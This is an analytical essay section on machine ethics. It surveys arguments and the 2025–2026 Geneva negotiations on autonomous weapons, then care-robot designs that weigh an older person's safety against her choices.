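In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Noel Sharkey (2012) argues that robots lack what they need to distinguish combatants from civilians. Their sensors can identify something as human but not much more. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for radar signals and dives on the source of any signal that isn't on its list of friendly ones. It cannot determine whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

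His deeper objection is that a programmer has to specify every element of a procedure, and the law does not define a civilian precisely enough for that. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, and the 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the matter to common sense. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons, wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians. By 2016 it was writing of "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties", which leaves slightly more room for progress.

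Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to limit the harm of an attack by choosing and aiming the weapon well, and the US military already had software for this. If an attack near a school would have killed 200 children, such software might reduce that to 50. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all when 50 children will die, and he thinks only an accountable commander can do that. Arkin's governor works on the easy problem and leaves the hard one to people.

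Sharkey calls the governor a back-end system that depends on information from other systems nobody has yet developed, and says it could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. He goes too far in saying that it has no inference engine, because the 2009 prototype included a program for logical reasoning. But he is right that the governor depends on other systems. The statement that the robot had identified its target was an input to the program, and Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of their research.

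Sharkey also blames the vocabulary. A researcher who names a piece of code "understand" may come to believe that it understands, and he thinks the words "ethical" and "humane" have the same effect when applied to robots. If a court orders a care home's owner to install a thermostat to keep the residents warm, nobody calls the thermostat ethical. The comparison suits a governor that applies a fixed list of prohibitions. It would be less apt for a system that could weigh unforeseen cases, but Arkin had not built one.

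Asaro starts from the guidance of the International Committee of the Red Cross on when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or to injure protected people. It must cause the harm directly, in a single causal step, and it must be meant to support one side against the other. Someone who shoots in self-defence against unlawful violence does not meet the last condition, even if a soldier is shooting back. To apply this guidance, a machine would have to understand motives, causes and the military situation together.

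Asaro argues that better software would not remove the problem. He reads the law as imposing a duty to deliberate about the lives at stake, which an automated process cannot fulfil however few mistakes it makes. He adds that the values compared in a proportionality judgement are not fixed beforehand, and that commanders partly set them by making the judgement. If he is right, even a machine that matched the verdicts of experienced commanders in every past case would only be copying a standard that commanders have to keep setting. Even if this is true of proportionality, it may not apply to every act of distinction, since recognising a tank in an empty desert does not seem to require much deliberation.

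### Narrowing the setting

Wood replies that these critics hold weapons to a duty that the law places on people. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and the law does not require it to. The soldier who uses it has to direct the attack at a lawful target and expect its effects to stay within legal limits. An autonomous weapon that sometimes mistakes farm machinery for armoured vehicles may therefore be lawful to use where there are no farms, but unlawful to use in a village at harvest time. Commanders have to know what the weapon does badly when they decide where to use it.

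Wood also narrows the judgement that the machine must make. Most autonomous weapons now in use or development attack equipment such as missiles, aircraft, ships and tanks, so they need to recognise objects, not states of mind. Soldiers who surrender must express that intention clearly, so a machine would have to recognise raised hands or a white flag but not guess hidden intentions. Wood says that machines can already recognise uniforms, and he cites claims that some South Korean sentry systems recognise several signs of surrender. If those claims are true, Sharkey's objection about sensors has weakened since 2012, at least for clear signs at close range.

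In a civil war without uniforms, Wood would have the weapon treat everyone as a civilian until they take a direct part in the fighting. It might look for people pointing weapons at friendly troops or at those the law protects. This would miss lookouts and people who lay bombs, but that mistake leaves a combatant alive rather than killing a civilian. It would also flag fewer civilians by mistake in the town example, because few civilians ever do what the machine looks for. Wood thinks such a weapon would be unlikely to attack protected people. That may be true on average, but the weapon could still attack the man in Asaro's self-defence case, who may look exactly like a fighter while defending his family from unlawful violence.

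Wood's most difficult example is an imaginary command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work in the building, and Wood supposes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small autonomous drone would kill the soldiers but would probably also shoot three to five civilians, because it misidentifies mops as rifles and telephone receivers as pistols. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful and normally obligatory, since attackers must choose the means that harms fewer civilians.

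Many people will feel that the drone does something worse than the bomb, because it picks out a cleaner and shoots her. Wood answers that only people carry out attacks in the legal sense, and the commander has directed this one at the building. The argument is consistent, but it depends heavily on comparing the drone with the bomb. If a person could confirm each target through the drone's camera, the commander would have a further precaution available and would have trouble defending the fully autonomous version. Wood also mentions that some scholars and the International Criminal Court would regard even the bomb as a breach of distinction, since the attacker knows it will kill the civilians inside.

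Both sides agree that the law addresses human beings. Asaro infers that a machine may not take over the decision to kill, and Wood infers that a machine need not satisfy the law by itself. These conclusions are closer than they sound, because Wood does not defend a weapon that decides for itself whether a command centre is worth twenty lives. In the command-centre example, people choose the target, decide what its destruction is worth and set the limit of twenty deaths. Wood delegates only the recognition of targets inside a space that people have already judged.

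The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, accepts in *Robots and respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than other critics have allowed. His remaining objection is about respect for the enemy and does not depend on error rates. However, a restricted domain may not stay restricted. An area that was empty when the weapon set off may have refugees in it an hour later, and a weapon that cannot detect them could attack even though the commander's judgement no longer applies. Limits on how far and for how long the weapon may search reduce this risk, as does a link that lets somebody call it back.

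### Recent work on proportionality

Researchers have returned to machine assessment of proportionality, so far mostly in simulations and written tests. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a person and an AI system planning an operation together for an hour. The operation would disable an air-defence network without firing on it, but could also cut civilian fibre-optic connections. The simulated team can at first reach a lawful balance between military advantage and civilian harm, but the balance is fragile. When uncertainty is high, the expected advantage falls below zero while the expected harm stays high.

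The fall occurs because military advantage in this model depends partly on authority, one of the variables that describe how the team works. A real air-defence network would not become less valuable because a planning team shared out authority differently. The simulation may be useful for understanding how such teams lose their balance, but its figure for advantage does not estimate what the target is worth, so it does not supply the missing unit.

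Tests of language models, the software behind chatbots, avoid the difficulty in another way. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions on military law. In one, the model must identify the main constraint on attacking a target whose destruction would probably kill or injure 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct option is that the attack may go ahead only if the civilian harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose this option from the rule alone, without judging whether 15 casualties would be excessive. No answer key could settle that without details of the target and the state of the war.

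## Weapons: the limits states have agreed and refused

Some weapons already choose and attack targets without anyone approving the shot, and governments have long accepted the defensive ones, such as the Phalanx gun. Singapore's delegate gave the usual reason at a meeting in Geneva in September 2026, arguing that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when a threat is seconds away (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, an automatic, unofficial transcript).

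Weapons that search for targets on land are more controversial. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, described growing alarm about the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, cited activists who say that armed drones able to strike by themselves have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread.

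Neither agency identifies a particular strike in which no person approved the target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often leaves the degree of human involvement in an attack unclear. One reason is that an operator may confirm a drone's target over a video link, or the same drone may finish the attack alone when the link fails, and the wreckage would look the same. Evidence that an army owns a weapon with this capability therefore does not show that the army has let it attack without a person confirming the target.

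### The experts' draft of December 2025

States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. For 2024 to 2026, they asked a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

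The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, covers autonomous weapons in the usual sense, including those whose target parameters a person set beforehand. The draft prohibits using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. For all other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures states should take to ensure it.

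One measure is to limit what types of targets a weapon can attack by itself, where and for how long it can operate, and how many attacks it can make. A commander might, for instance, send a drone to look only for tanks, in one valley, for forty minutes, and let it attack no more than three. The limits on time and area reduce the risk that civilians arrive after launch, and the cap on attacks requires someone to look again before the drone does more damage.

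Under the other measures, the weapon could not significantly change its mission without human intervention, even by learning in the field. It would have to allow timely deactivation or be able to destroy or disable itself, and it would attack only military objects within a defined perimeter.

The draft sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres. The term "context-appropriate" leaves those limits to the state using the weapon, since an interceptor on the open sea needs different limits from a drone near a town. The draft also uses "should" for these measures, which is weaker than its wording for prohibitions.

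### What states deleted in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report in the early hours of 5 September, but its official date is 4 September because the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had stopped the clock. A week later he summarised the result at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records his summary. *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, lists what had been dropped. The table combines both accounts and adds a clause that the chair removed on 3 September.

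| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (December) | "Control and human judgement" |
| Which law applies | International law, in particular international humanitarian law (December) | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | The chain of command gives "due regard" to ethical considerations (December) | No reference |
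| Design and development | Designers and developers must take the rules into account (December) | No reference |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law (December) | No such clause |
| Technical qualities | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (July 2026) | Only that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects |

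Human Rights Watch says the change in the second row narrows the text to humanitarian law alone, but the chair's wording is a little wider. It resembles a phrase the United States had proposed, which Norway's delegate read as still covering human rights law wherever that law applies in armed conflict.

The chair removed the clause on manufacture and left it for future negotiations because of a disagreement over its verb. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria regretted the removal, and Armenia would have liked the text to address the risk that such weapons end up in other hands.

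A Washington Post investigation, which Adevărul relayed in *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, describes some fifteen hours of pressure from the United States and Russia on the last day. The cameras were off and the campaigners had left at the organisers' request. The two countries' delegations each had about ten lawyers, roughly double the number in many others, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments. According to the investigation, states deleted a rule requiring a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The December draft contains no such rule. It calls for a human assessment of legal obligations and defines autonomous weapons as ones that attack without an operator's intervention.

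The final definition is also open to argument. Before it was adopted, the chair said, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. But he distinguished between a class of targets, from which the weapon selects what to attack, and a specific group that military personnel have identified themselves. Only a weapon used against a class of targets clearly falls within the definition. A drone that searches for any tank in a valley is covered, while one sent against a particular tank column may not be, even if it selects which tank to hit.

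### "Control and human judgement"

In the December phrase, "human" applied to both "judgement" and "control". During the final week the chair proposed reversing their order, which left "human" applying only to "judgement". Campaigners objected at once. In a statement published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked states to keep "human" applied to both.

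In the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate gives the clearest reason for writing "human control" rather than only "control". The delegate said that people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and can still switch the weapon off. A text that mentions human judgement but only "control", the delegate argued, might suggest that a machine can control itself.

Israel supported the new order because the old one "strongly invites" the reading that someone must supervise the weapon continuously. Its delegate pointed out that people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, plan a mission or decide to activate the weapon. The United Kingdom added that direct human control is only one of many ways armed forces control their weapons.

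Norway accepted much of this. It agreed with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that human control need not be constant or direct. The ICRC's delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, not necessarily the weapon itself. The serious disagreement was about what happens after launch. Suppose a commander correctly judges at eight o'clock that only military vehicles use a certain road and releases a drone over it for two hours. At nine, buses carrying refugees arrive. If a sound judgement before activation is enough, the commander has complied with the text. Norway's delegate argued that it is not always enough, because Additional Protocol I requires constant care and so a fresh assessment when circumstances change. People must then be able to act on the new assessment, for example by recalling the drone.

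Singapore feared that this would make autonomous air defence impossible. Norway replied that people don't need the capacity to act unless the law calls for a judgement. This answers the concern for a missile interceptor, since the crew can decide before switching it on whether the surrounding airspace is safe enough. Norway's condition would restrict the drone above the road much more.

In March the United States had proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead of human control, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Pakistan later replied that care describes how a commander behaves, while capacity describes what the commander is able to do. For example, a very careful officer may still have launched a weapon that nobody can call back.

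Campaigners wanted a phrase that would add to what commanders must do. Türkiye was able to accept the final wording because it read "control and human judgement" as adding no such duties. In a statement for the record, it said that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control at every phase of use. It also said that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding treaty.

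### The Red Cross proposal on weapons that target people

In the same session, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed stricter limits. These would prohibit developing or using any autonomous weapon that reacts to a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

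The second limit would bar autonomous weapons from targeting objects that become military through their use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A tank doesn't change in this way, and a warship usually doesn't either. The power station in the previous section would be off limits to an autonomous weapon even while it supplied an army, although a commander could still lawfully attack it by other means.

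The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also says that armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify such weapons, and that police might adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

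The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons that target people, so it would still permit a drone that attacks tanks, even though the attack will usually kill the crew. The ban is narrower than Misselhorn's rule that machines should make no life-and-death decisions about humans, but it is easier to apply because an inspector could examine the weapon's target profile. It protects tank crews less well than soldiers on foot, since a crew may climb out and surrender while the tank still matches the profile.

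In Wood's imaginary command centre, the ban would rule out the drone, and the commander might use the deadlier bomb instead. Where enemy jamming keeps an operator from confirming each target, the ban may save no one in that attack. The case for it then depends on its effect on attacks elsewhere and on the danger of such weapons spreading.

The final September text left out both limits. Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on targeting people, but it had already told the experts that this ban could wait for treaty negotiations.

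### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that supported a treaty.

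Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, said participants settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak reported in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News.

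Russia had set out its position at the September preparatory meeting. It believes that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that these weapons could reduce harm, and it sees no convincing argument for further prohibitions. It agrees that human control matters but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. Campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction in November.

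The United States also opposes binding rules and prefers national guidelines. Its delegate nevertheless asked for more meeting time than before, with subgroups for legal and technical questions, so that experts could work out how existing law applies. Austria held that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing and that only a negotiation with a definite aim would bring results. China's delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to everyone, which does not commit China to supporting or opposing a treaty.

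The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. It pointed out that in October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee (the disarmament committee) had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A year earlier, the General Assembly had asked the experts to finish their text "with a view to future negotiations".

Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as another place to negotiate because it can decide by vote. Russia calls negotiating there counterproductive. South Africa wants negotiations but also warned against moving them out of the CCW, because the CCW includes states with very different armies and security interests. The main military powers can block a treaty in the CCW, but if states negotiated one through the General Assembly, those powers could still decline to join it.

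### US policy and the dispute with Anthropic

Until states agree on more, national policy determines much of what a commander may delegate. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks while an operator supervises.

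The policy may soon change. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump asked for the directive to be updated, and officials were still revising it in the autumn, according to the Washington Post's account in Adevărul. Some observers speculate that the American position in Geneva hints at what the revision will contain.

Early in 2026 the department also came into conflict with a supplier, Anthropic, which prohibited the use of its AI model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Varella, who follows the Geneva talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, writes that the department pressed the company to change its terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The government then designated Anthropic a "supply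 chain risk". Varella calls this retaliation, but her group campaigns against such weapons, and the designation alone does not prove the government's motive.

Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Under the wording, which Varella reports only as alleged, OpenAI's system would not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If this wording is correct, the promise adds no limit beyond those requirements. The department's directive calls for appropriate human judgement, not human control of every attack, and the department can rewrite it.

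Amodei's objection, as quoted, is also limited because it concerns how reliable present systems are, which better engineering could fix. The ICRC's concerns about police use and armed groups would instead grow if the weapons worked well.

### Whether existing law is enough

Every state in these talks says that humanitarian law, including the duties of distinction and proportionality, covers autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether the law needs additions.

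Israel gave the most careful argument against a compulsory list of limits. The law requires an attack to meet its standards but leaves armed forces to decide how. Limits on time, area or targets can help, but which ones help depends on the weapon and the place. A compulsory list could force a ship's crew to add a safeguard that slows the defence without protecting civilians. India's delegate added that states should be wary of fixing detailed rules now because the technology is changing quickly. Navies have used missile interceptors for decades without a special treaty, which supports the case against a compulsory list.

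The other side accepts the outcome but doubts that general rules are precise enough to secure it. A soldier firing a rifle knows what is in front of it, but someone who releases a drone for several hours has to judge circumstances that have not arisen yet, and the old rules do not specify how long that judgement remains valid. The ICRC therefore wants a text that clarifies how the law applies to these weapons and adds measures specific to them. States adopted the CCW's protocols on mines and blinding lasers for a similar reason, because they did not think general principles were enough.

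"Existing law" also differs from one army to another. Austria warned of many national interpretations. Türkiye, for example, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it stated in September that it would conduct legal reviews of weapons according to its own obligations. It added that its consent to the text did not make the text's wording customary law binding on everyone.

This makes the case for new rules weakest for interceptors and strongest for weapons that search a large area for a long time. Even for those weapons, a treaty modelled on the December draft would settle less than its supporters might hope. One commander could release a drone for forty minutes and another could release the same model for two days, and the draft has no figure to show that the second had gone too far. If the draft's measures became compulsory, both commanders would have to set a limit in advance and be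 ready to defend it.

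## Care robots: weighing an older person's safety against their choices

A care robot's mistakes usually do less harm than a weapon's, and do it more slowly, but they all affect the same person. An older woman who gets unnecessary reminders for three months may switch the robot off, and then nobody will notice if she forgets her insulin. The robot also has to judge when to accept her refusal and when to tell a nurse or her daughter. These judgements are easiest to examine for people who can still decide for themselves, since dementia raises further problems of consent.

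### What a care robot has to predict

When someone refuses a dose, the robot needs to estimate the worst that could happen and how soon. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) sort medicines into three levels by how much harm a missed dose can do: missing a painkiller does no substantial harm to health, missing blood-pressure tablets can cause some problems, and missing insulin can be fatal. Their model also counts earlier missed doses, because the danger grows with each one. Similarly, skipping one lunch rarely matters, but skipping lunch for a week does.

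A doctor can supply rough figures for all of this, but nobody can look up how much distress a tenth reminder causes. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) describes the Utilibot, a home robot proposed by Christopher Cloos that would use a person's vital signs to measure her welfare. A smartwatch or similar device would track her pulse, temperature and blood oxygen while sensors monitored the house, and the robot would learn which changes around her affected her health. It might notice the early signs of a stroke and call an ambulance. But vital signs are only a proxy for welfare. Her pulse may stay normal while she resents the monitoring that the robot depends on for its data. Misselhorn objects that Cloos does not ask how the design fits with privacy.

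The robot must also predict how much the person it cares for values privacy and independence. If two women with the same heart condition have each sat in a chair for an hour without getting up, one may fear a stroke and be glad that the robot checks on her, while the other may be reading and want it to go away.

A broken hip is sudden, visible on an X-ray and bad for almost everyone, whereas the effects of nagging build up slowly, vary from person to person and mostly fade when the robot stops. This makes reminders far more suitable than missile strikes for learning by trial and error, because a robot that speaks too often one day can speak less the next. However, a missed dose that goes badly ends up in a hospital record, while a month of irritation goes unrecorded. Designers who adjust a robot in response to recorded harm will therefore tend to make it remind people more and more.

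### How the Andersons score an action

The Andersons' first program in this field was a utilitarian adviser called Jeremy, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The user rated how pleasant or unpleasant each possible action would be for everyone affected, on a scale from 2 to −2, and entered how likely that result was. Jeremy then calculated which action had the best balance of pleasure over suffering. The Andersons came to doubt utilitarianism, partly because it can treat people unfairly, and turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a weightier one overrides it in a particular case.

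Ross thought people judge by intuition which duty matters more. A machine can't do that, so the Andersons had to find a principle it could apply. They took three duties from medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. They scored each possible action on each duty, from +2 for strongly satisfying it to −2 for strongly violating it.

Misselhorn gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. He understands the consequences, and the likely complications are not too serious. Accepting his refusal scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for doing good. Continuing to persuade him scores −1, +1 and +1. Adding the scores gives 0 for accepting and +1 for persuading, so the nurse would have to keep trying. But that result depends on counting the missed antibiotic twice, once as a harm and once as a lost benefit.

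The Andersons avoid simple addition by having software infer a principle from ethicists' verdicts. MedEthEx, a program that advised health workers, had 18 possible combinations of scores. The software inferred a principle from the ethicists' answers to four of them, and that principle was also correct for the other 14. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, points out that MedEthEx was a proof of concept that nobody tested with users in a real setting. A nurse could also ignore its advice, whereas the Andersons' next system, EthEl (short for "ethical eldercare robot"), had to choose for itself whether to speak to a patient or call someone.

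### One refused dose

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, score the two ways a robot can respond when someone refuses medicine. Notifying an overseer gets 1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, written (1, −1). Keeping quiet gets (−1, 1). Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −2), so notifying gains as much in preventing harm as it loses in respecting autonomy, and the scores alone don't show which response is better. The Andersons judge that preventing harm is more important in this case, and the software learns from that judgment.

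They then worked with an ethicist on a fuller version with three duties. Harm and autonomy run from −1 to 1, and benefit from −2 to 2. From a set of cases, their GenEth software learned to prefer notifying if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Notifying is at least 1 point better than keeping quiet at preventing harm.
- It is at least 3 points better at providing benefit.
- It is at most 1 point worse on harm, 3 points worse on benefit and 1 point worse on autonomy.

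The table applies this principle to three refused doses. The harm and autonomy scores in the top row are the Andersons' own, and the other scores are illustrative and use the same scale. Each set lists harm, benefit and autonomy in that order.

| What the person loses by refusing | Notify | Keep quiet | Difference | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from harm | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | Notify |
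| A small benefit, with no harm | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | Keep quiet |
| A large benefit, with no harm | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | Notify |

The conditions about harm and large benefits do not mention autonomy, so once a refusal would cause enough harm, the robot notifies someone however strongly the person objects and however good her reasons are. If notifying is exactly 1 point better on harm, the first condition favours notifying, but comparing the two actions in the opposite order usually makes the third condition favour keeping quiet. The Andersons let the robot choose any of the actions that rank equally, so whether the nurse hears about such a refusal could be arbitrary.

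According to Misselhorn, a doctor or nurse gives EthEl the time the dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, and similar information about the benefit. EthEl then recalculates the scores as the hours pass. Suppose a dose is due at noon and the full harm of missing it would occur at six in the evening. If the harm difference rises evenly from 0 to 2, it passes 1 at three o'clock. Before three, the robot can accept "later" and remind the person again. After three, under its learned principle, it notifies someone. A simpler device that always called the doctor after three refusals might do so by half past twelve or not until the evening, depending only on how often it asked.

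The Andersons tell a similar story about an imagined day in an assisted living facility. A resident has medicine to make him more comfortable, but he is deep in conversation and says he will take it later. The robot accepts the delay and continues its rounds. Later it reminds him again, because a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. When he ignores the reminder, the robot explains the problem, and when he still doesn't answer, it informs a nurse.

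This is sensible behaviour in a building where nurses are already nearby. It would be more intrusive in a private home, where the message might go to his son at work, but the autonomy scores would be the same unless someone changed them. The man might also prefer an hour of pain to breaking off the conversation. The Andersons count the pain as harm, and avoiding harm then overrides his choice. They allow a robot to get some of its values by asking the user, but the principle for weighing those values comes from ethicists and applies to everyone.

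### The robot built with Vincent Berenz

The Andersons' early demonstration used a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall that can recognise faces, talk and bring someone their tablets. They acknowledged in *Scientific American* that the robot could choose among only a few options, such as whether and when to remind a patient again. They then worked with the roboticist Vincent Berenz to build a version that chooses among six actions and checks them against seven duties. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report running it both in simulation and on a real robot.

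The robot starts with yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low, a reminder is due, the patient has refused medicine or she has not moved for a long time. It uses these to fill in a table scoring each action against its duties, then applies its principle to rank the actions and carries out the highest-ranked one. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, gives one such table, from which the robot chooses to remind the patient. The version here omits three duties that score zero for every action, and its last column adds up the remaining scores.

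| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Do good | Respect autonomy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Simple addition would tie charging, reminding and seeking a task at −1. The principle breaks the tie in favour of reminding, the only action that honours a commitment. Ranking all the actions also lets the robot do more than avoid forbidden behaviour. It looks for something useful to do when nothing is urgent, and it charges itself when nothing matters more, since it needs power to remind anyone.

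The autonomy column makes a large moral assumption, that notifying someone else is twice as bad for the patient's autonomy as warning her directly. That ratio seems about right for many people, but a woman who talks to her nurse every day might not mind at all, while someone hiding an illness from his family might mind ten times as much.

### A robot that learns its user's values

Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, objects to giving ethicists this authority. Reasonable people weigh the same considerations differently, and she sees no clear way to tell experts in ethics from other people. The person who has to take the medicine has more right to decide than a panel does. She also thinks three duties are too few, because they do not separate physical health from mental well-being and they leave out dignity, privacy and the value of company. The Andersons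 have since tried to include public opinion, but Misselhorn replies that this only adds the majority's paternalism to the experts'.

Her alternative would learn how its user ranks these values. Researchers would first interview older people, relatives and carers about what matters to them in care. They would organise the answers using the capability approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, which lists what people need to be able to do and be to flourish. They would then write scenarios where the values conflict. In one, the user sits still for a long time, and the robot can either ask whether she is all right or leave her alone. In another, it can either send her medical readings to a hospital or keep them in the house.

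During a training phase, the user chooses what the robot should do in a series of scenarios, and the robot builds a profile of her values from her answers. If she ranks independence high and worries little about her health, the robot intervenes less. It keeps updating the profile as she corrects it, and she can override any decision. Misselhorn calls the result a *moral avatar*, a representation or extension of the user's moral character. Misselhorn would rather have the robot ask the user about her values than infer them from her behaviour, because somebody who cares about privacy may not want a machine to study her.

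Misselhorn restricts the avatar to physically frail people who can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. This restriction is necessary, because a robot can't extend a person's judgement once she can no longer exercise it. But it also means that the avatar's users could answer most of the robot's questions themselves. Misselhorn replies that they can't always do so at the right moment. For example, a person who is about to forget her tablets won't tell the robot to remind her.

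The right to override is harder to fit into the scheme. If the user can always overrule the robot, her profile affects only what it does before she objects. That works well for reminders, but it also means the robot can never alert anyone against her wishes, even if she chose in training to put her health first. A user might want the robot to keep to that choice despite a later bad mood, just as people ask a friend not to give their cigarettes back.

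An older person's stated values may also reflect hardship. Misselhorn discusses older people who have come to believe that they do not deserve treatment because they are useless to society. A robot that learned this view from them would leave them alone when they needed help. Misselhorn suggests discussing such problems in interviews and focus groups, but researchers use those conversations to help draw up the general list of values. The user sets her own weights later, at home, when she may again be too modest to ask for anything.

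The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh goes further and questions whether autonomy should guide care at all, since care relationships rest on dependence and vulnerability. Misselhorn thinks this risks patronising people who say they want independence. But she agrees that nobody should have to use such a system, and that it must not leave its user without human company.

### Robots with adjustable settings

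A designer can also give the robot a few settings instead of having it learn a whole profile. Ramanayake and Nallur simulate a resident who postpones a dose, then promises to take it and doesn't. The robot can remind him again, record the missed dose or report it at once to an off-site care worker. Its rule is to report broken promises, but it can make an exception if an expert has favoured one in similar cases and the exception fits the robot's "character", which consists of adjustable preferences for autonomy and wellbeing and a tolerance for risk.

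Two of the four characters tested had a high tolerance for risk and differed only in which value came first. The table shows how these two handled a resident who had not missed any earlier doses.

| Medicine | Autonomy first | Wellbeing first |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | Reminds him again, then only records the missed dose | Reminds him again, then alerts the care worker after the second broken promise |
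| Blood-pressure tablets | Alerts after the second broken promise | Alerts after the first |
| Insulin | Alerts after the first | Alerts after the first |

The settings matter most when little is at stake, which is probably when people want to be able to choose. But even the robot whose settings most favoured autonomy would report a missed insulin dose against the resident's wishes. A robot set to a low tolerance for risk handled the painkiller worse, because it kept reminding the resident and would not call anyone.

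The researchers asked two ethicists to rate the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5. Nearly all the scores were 3 or higher, except for a 2 given to a robot that repeatedly asked about a painkiller after two earlier missed doses. One ethicist also gave lower scores to the robots set to favour autonomy because they alerted the care worker about blood-pressure tablets, when the ethicist expected them to put autonomy first even against expert advice. The study used only two raters and a simulated resident, so it cannot establish how actual residents would react.

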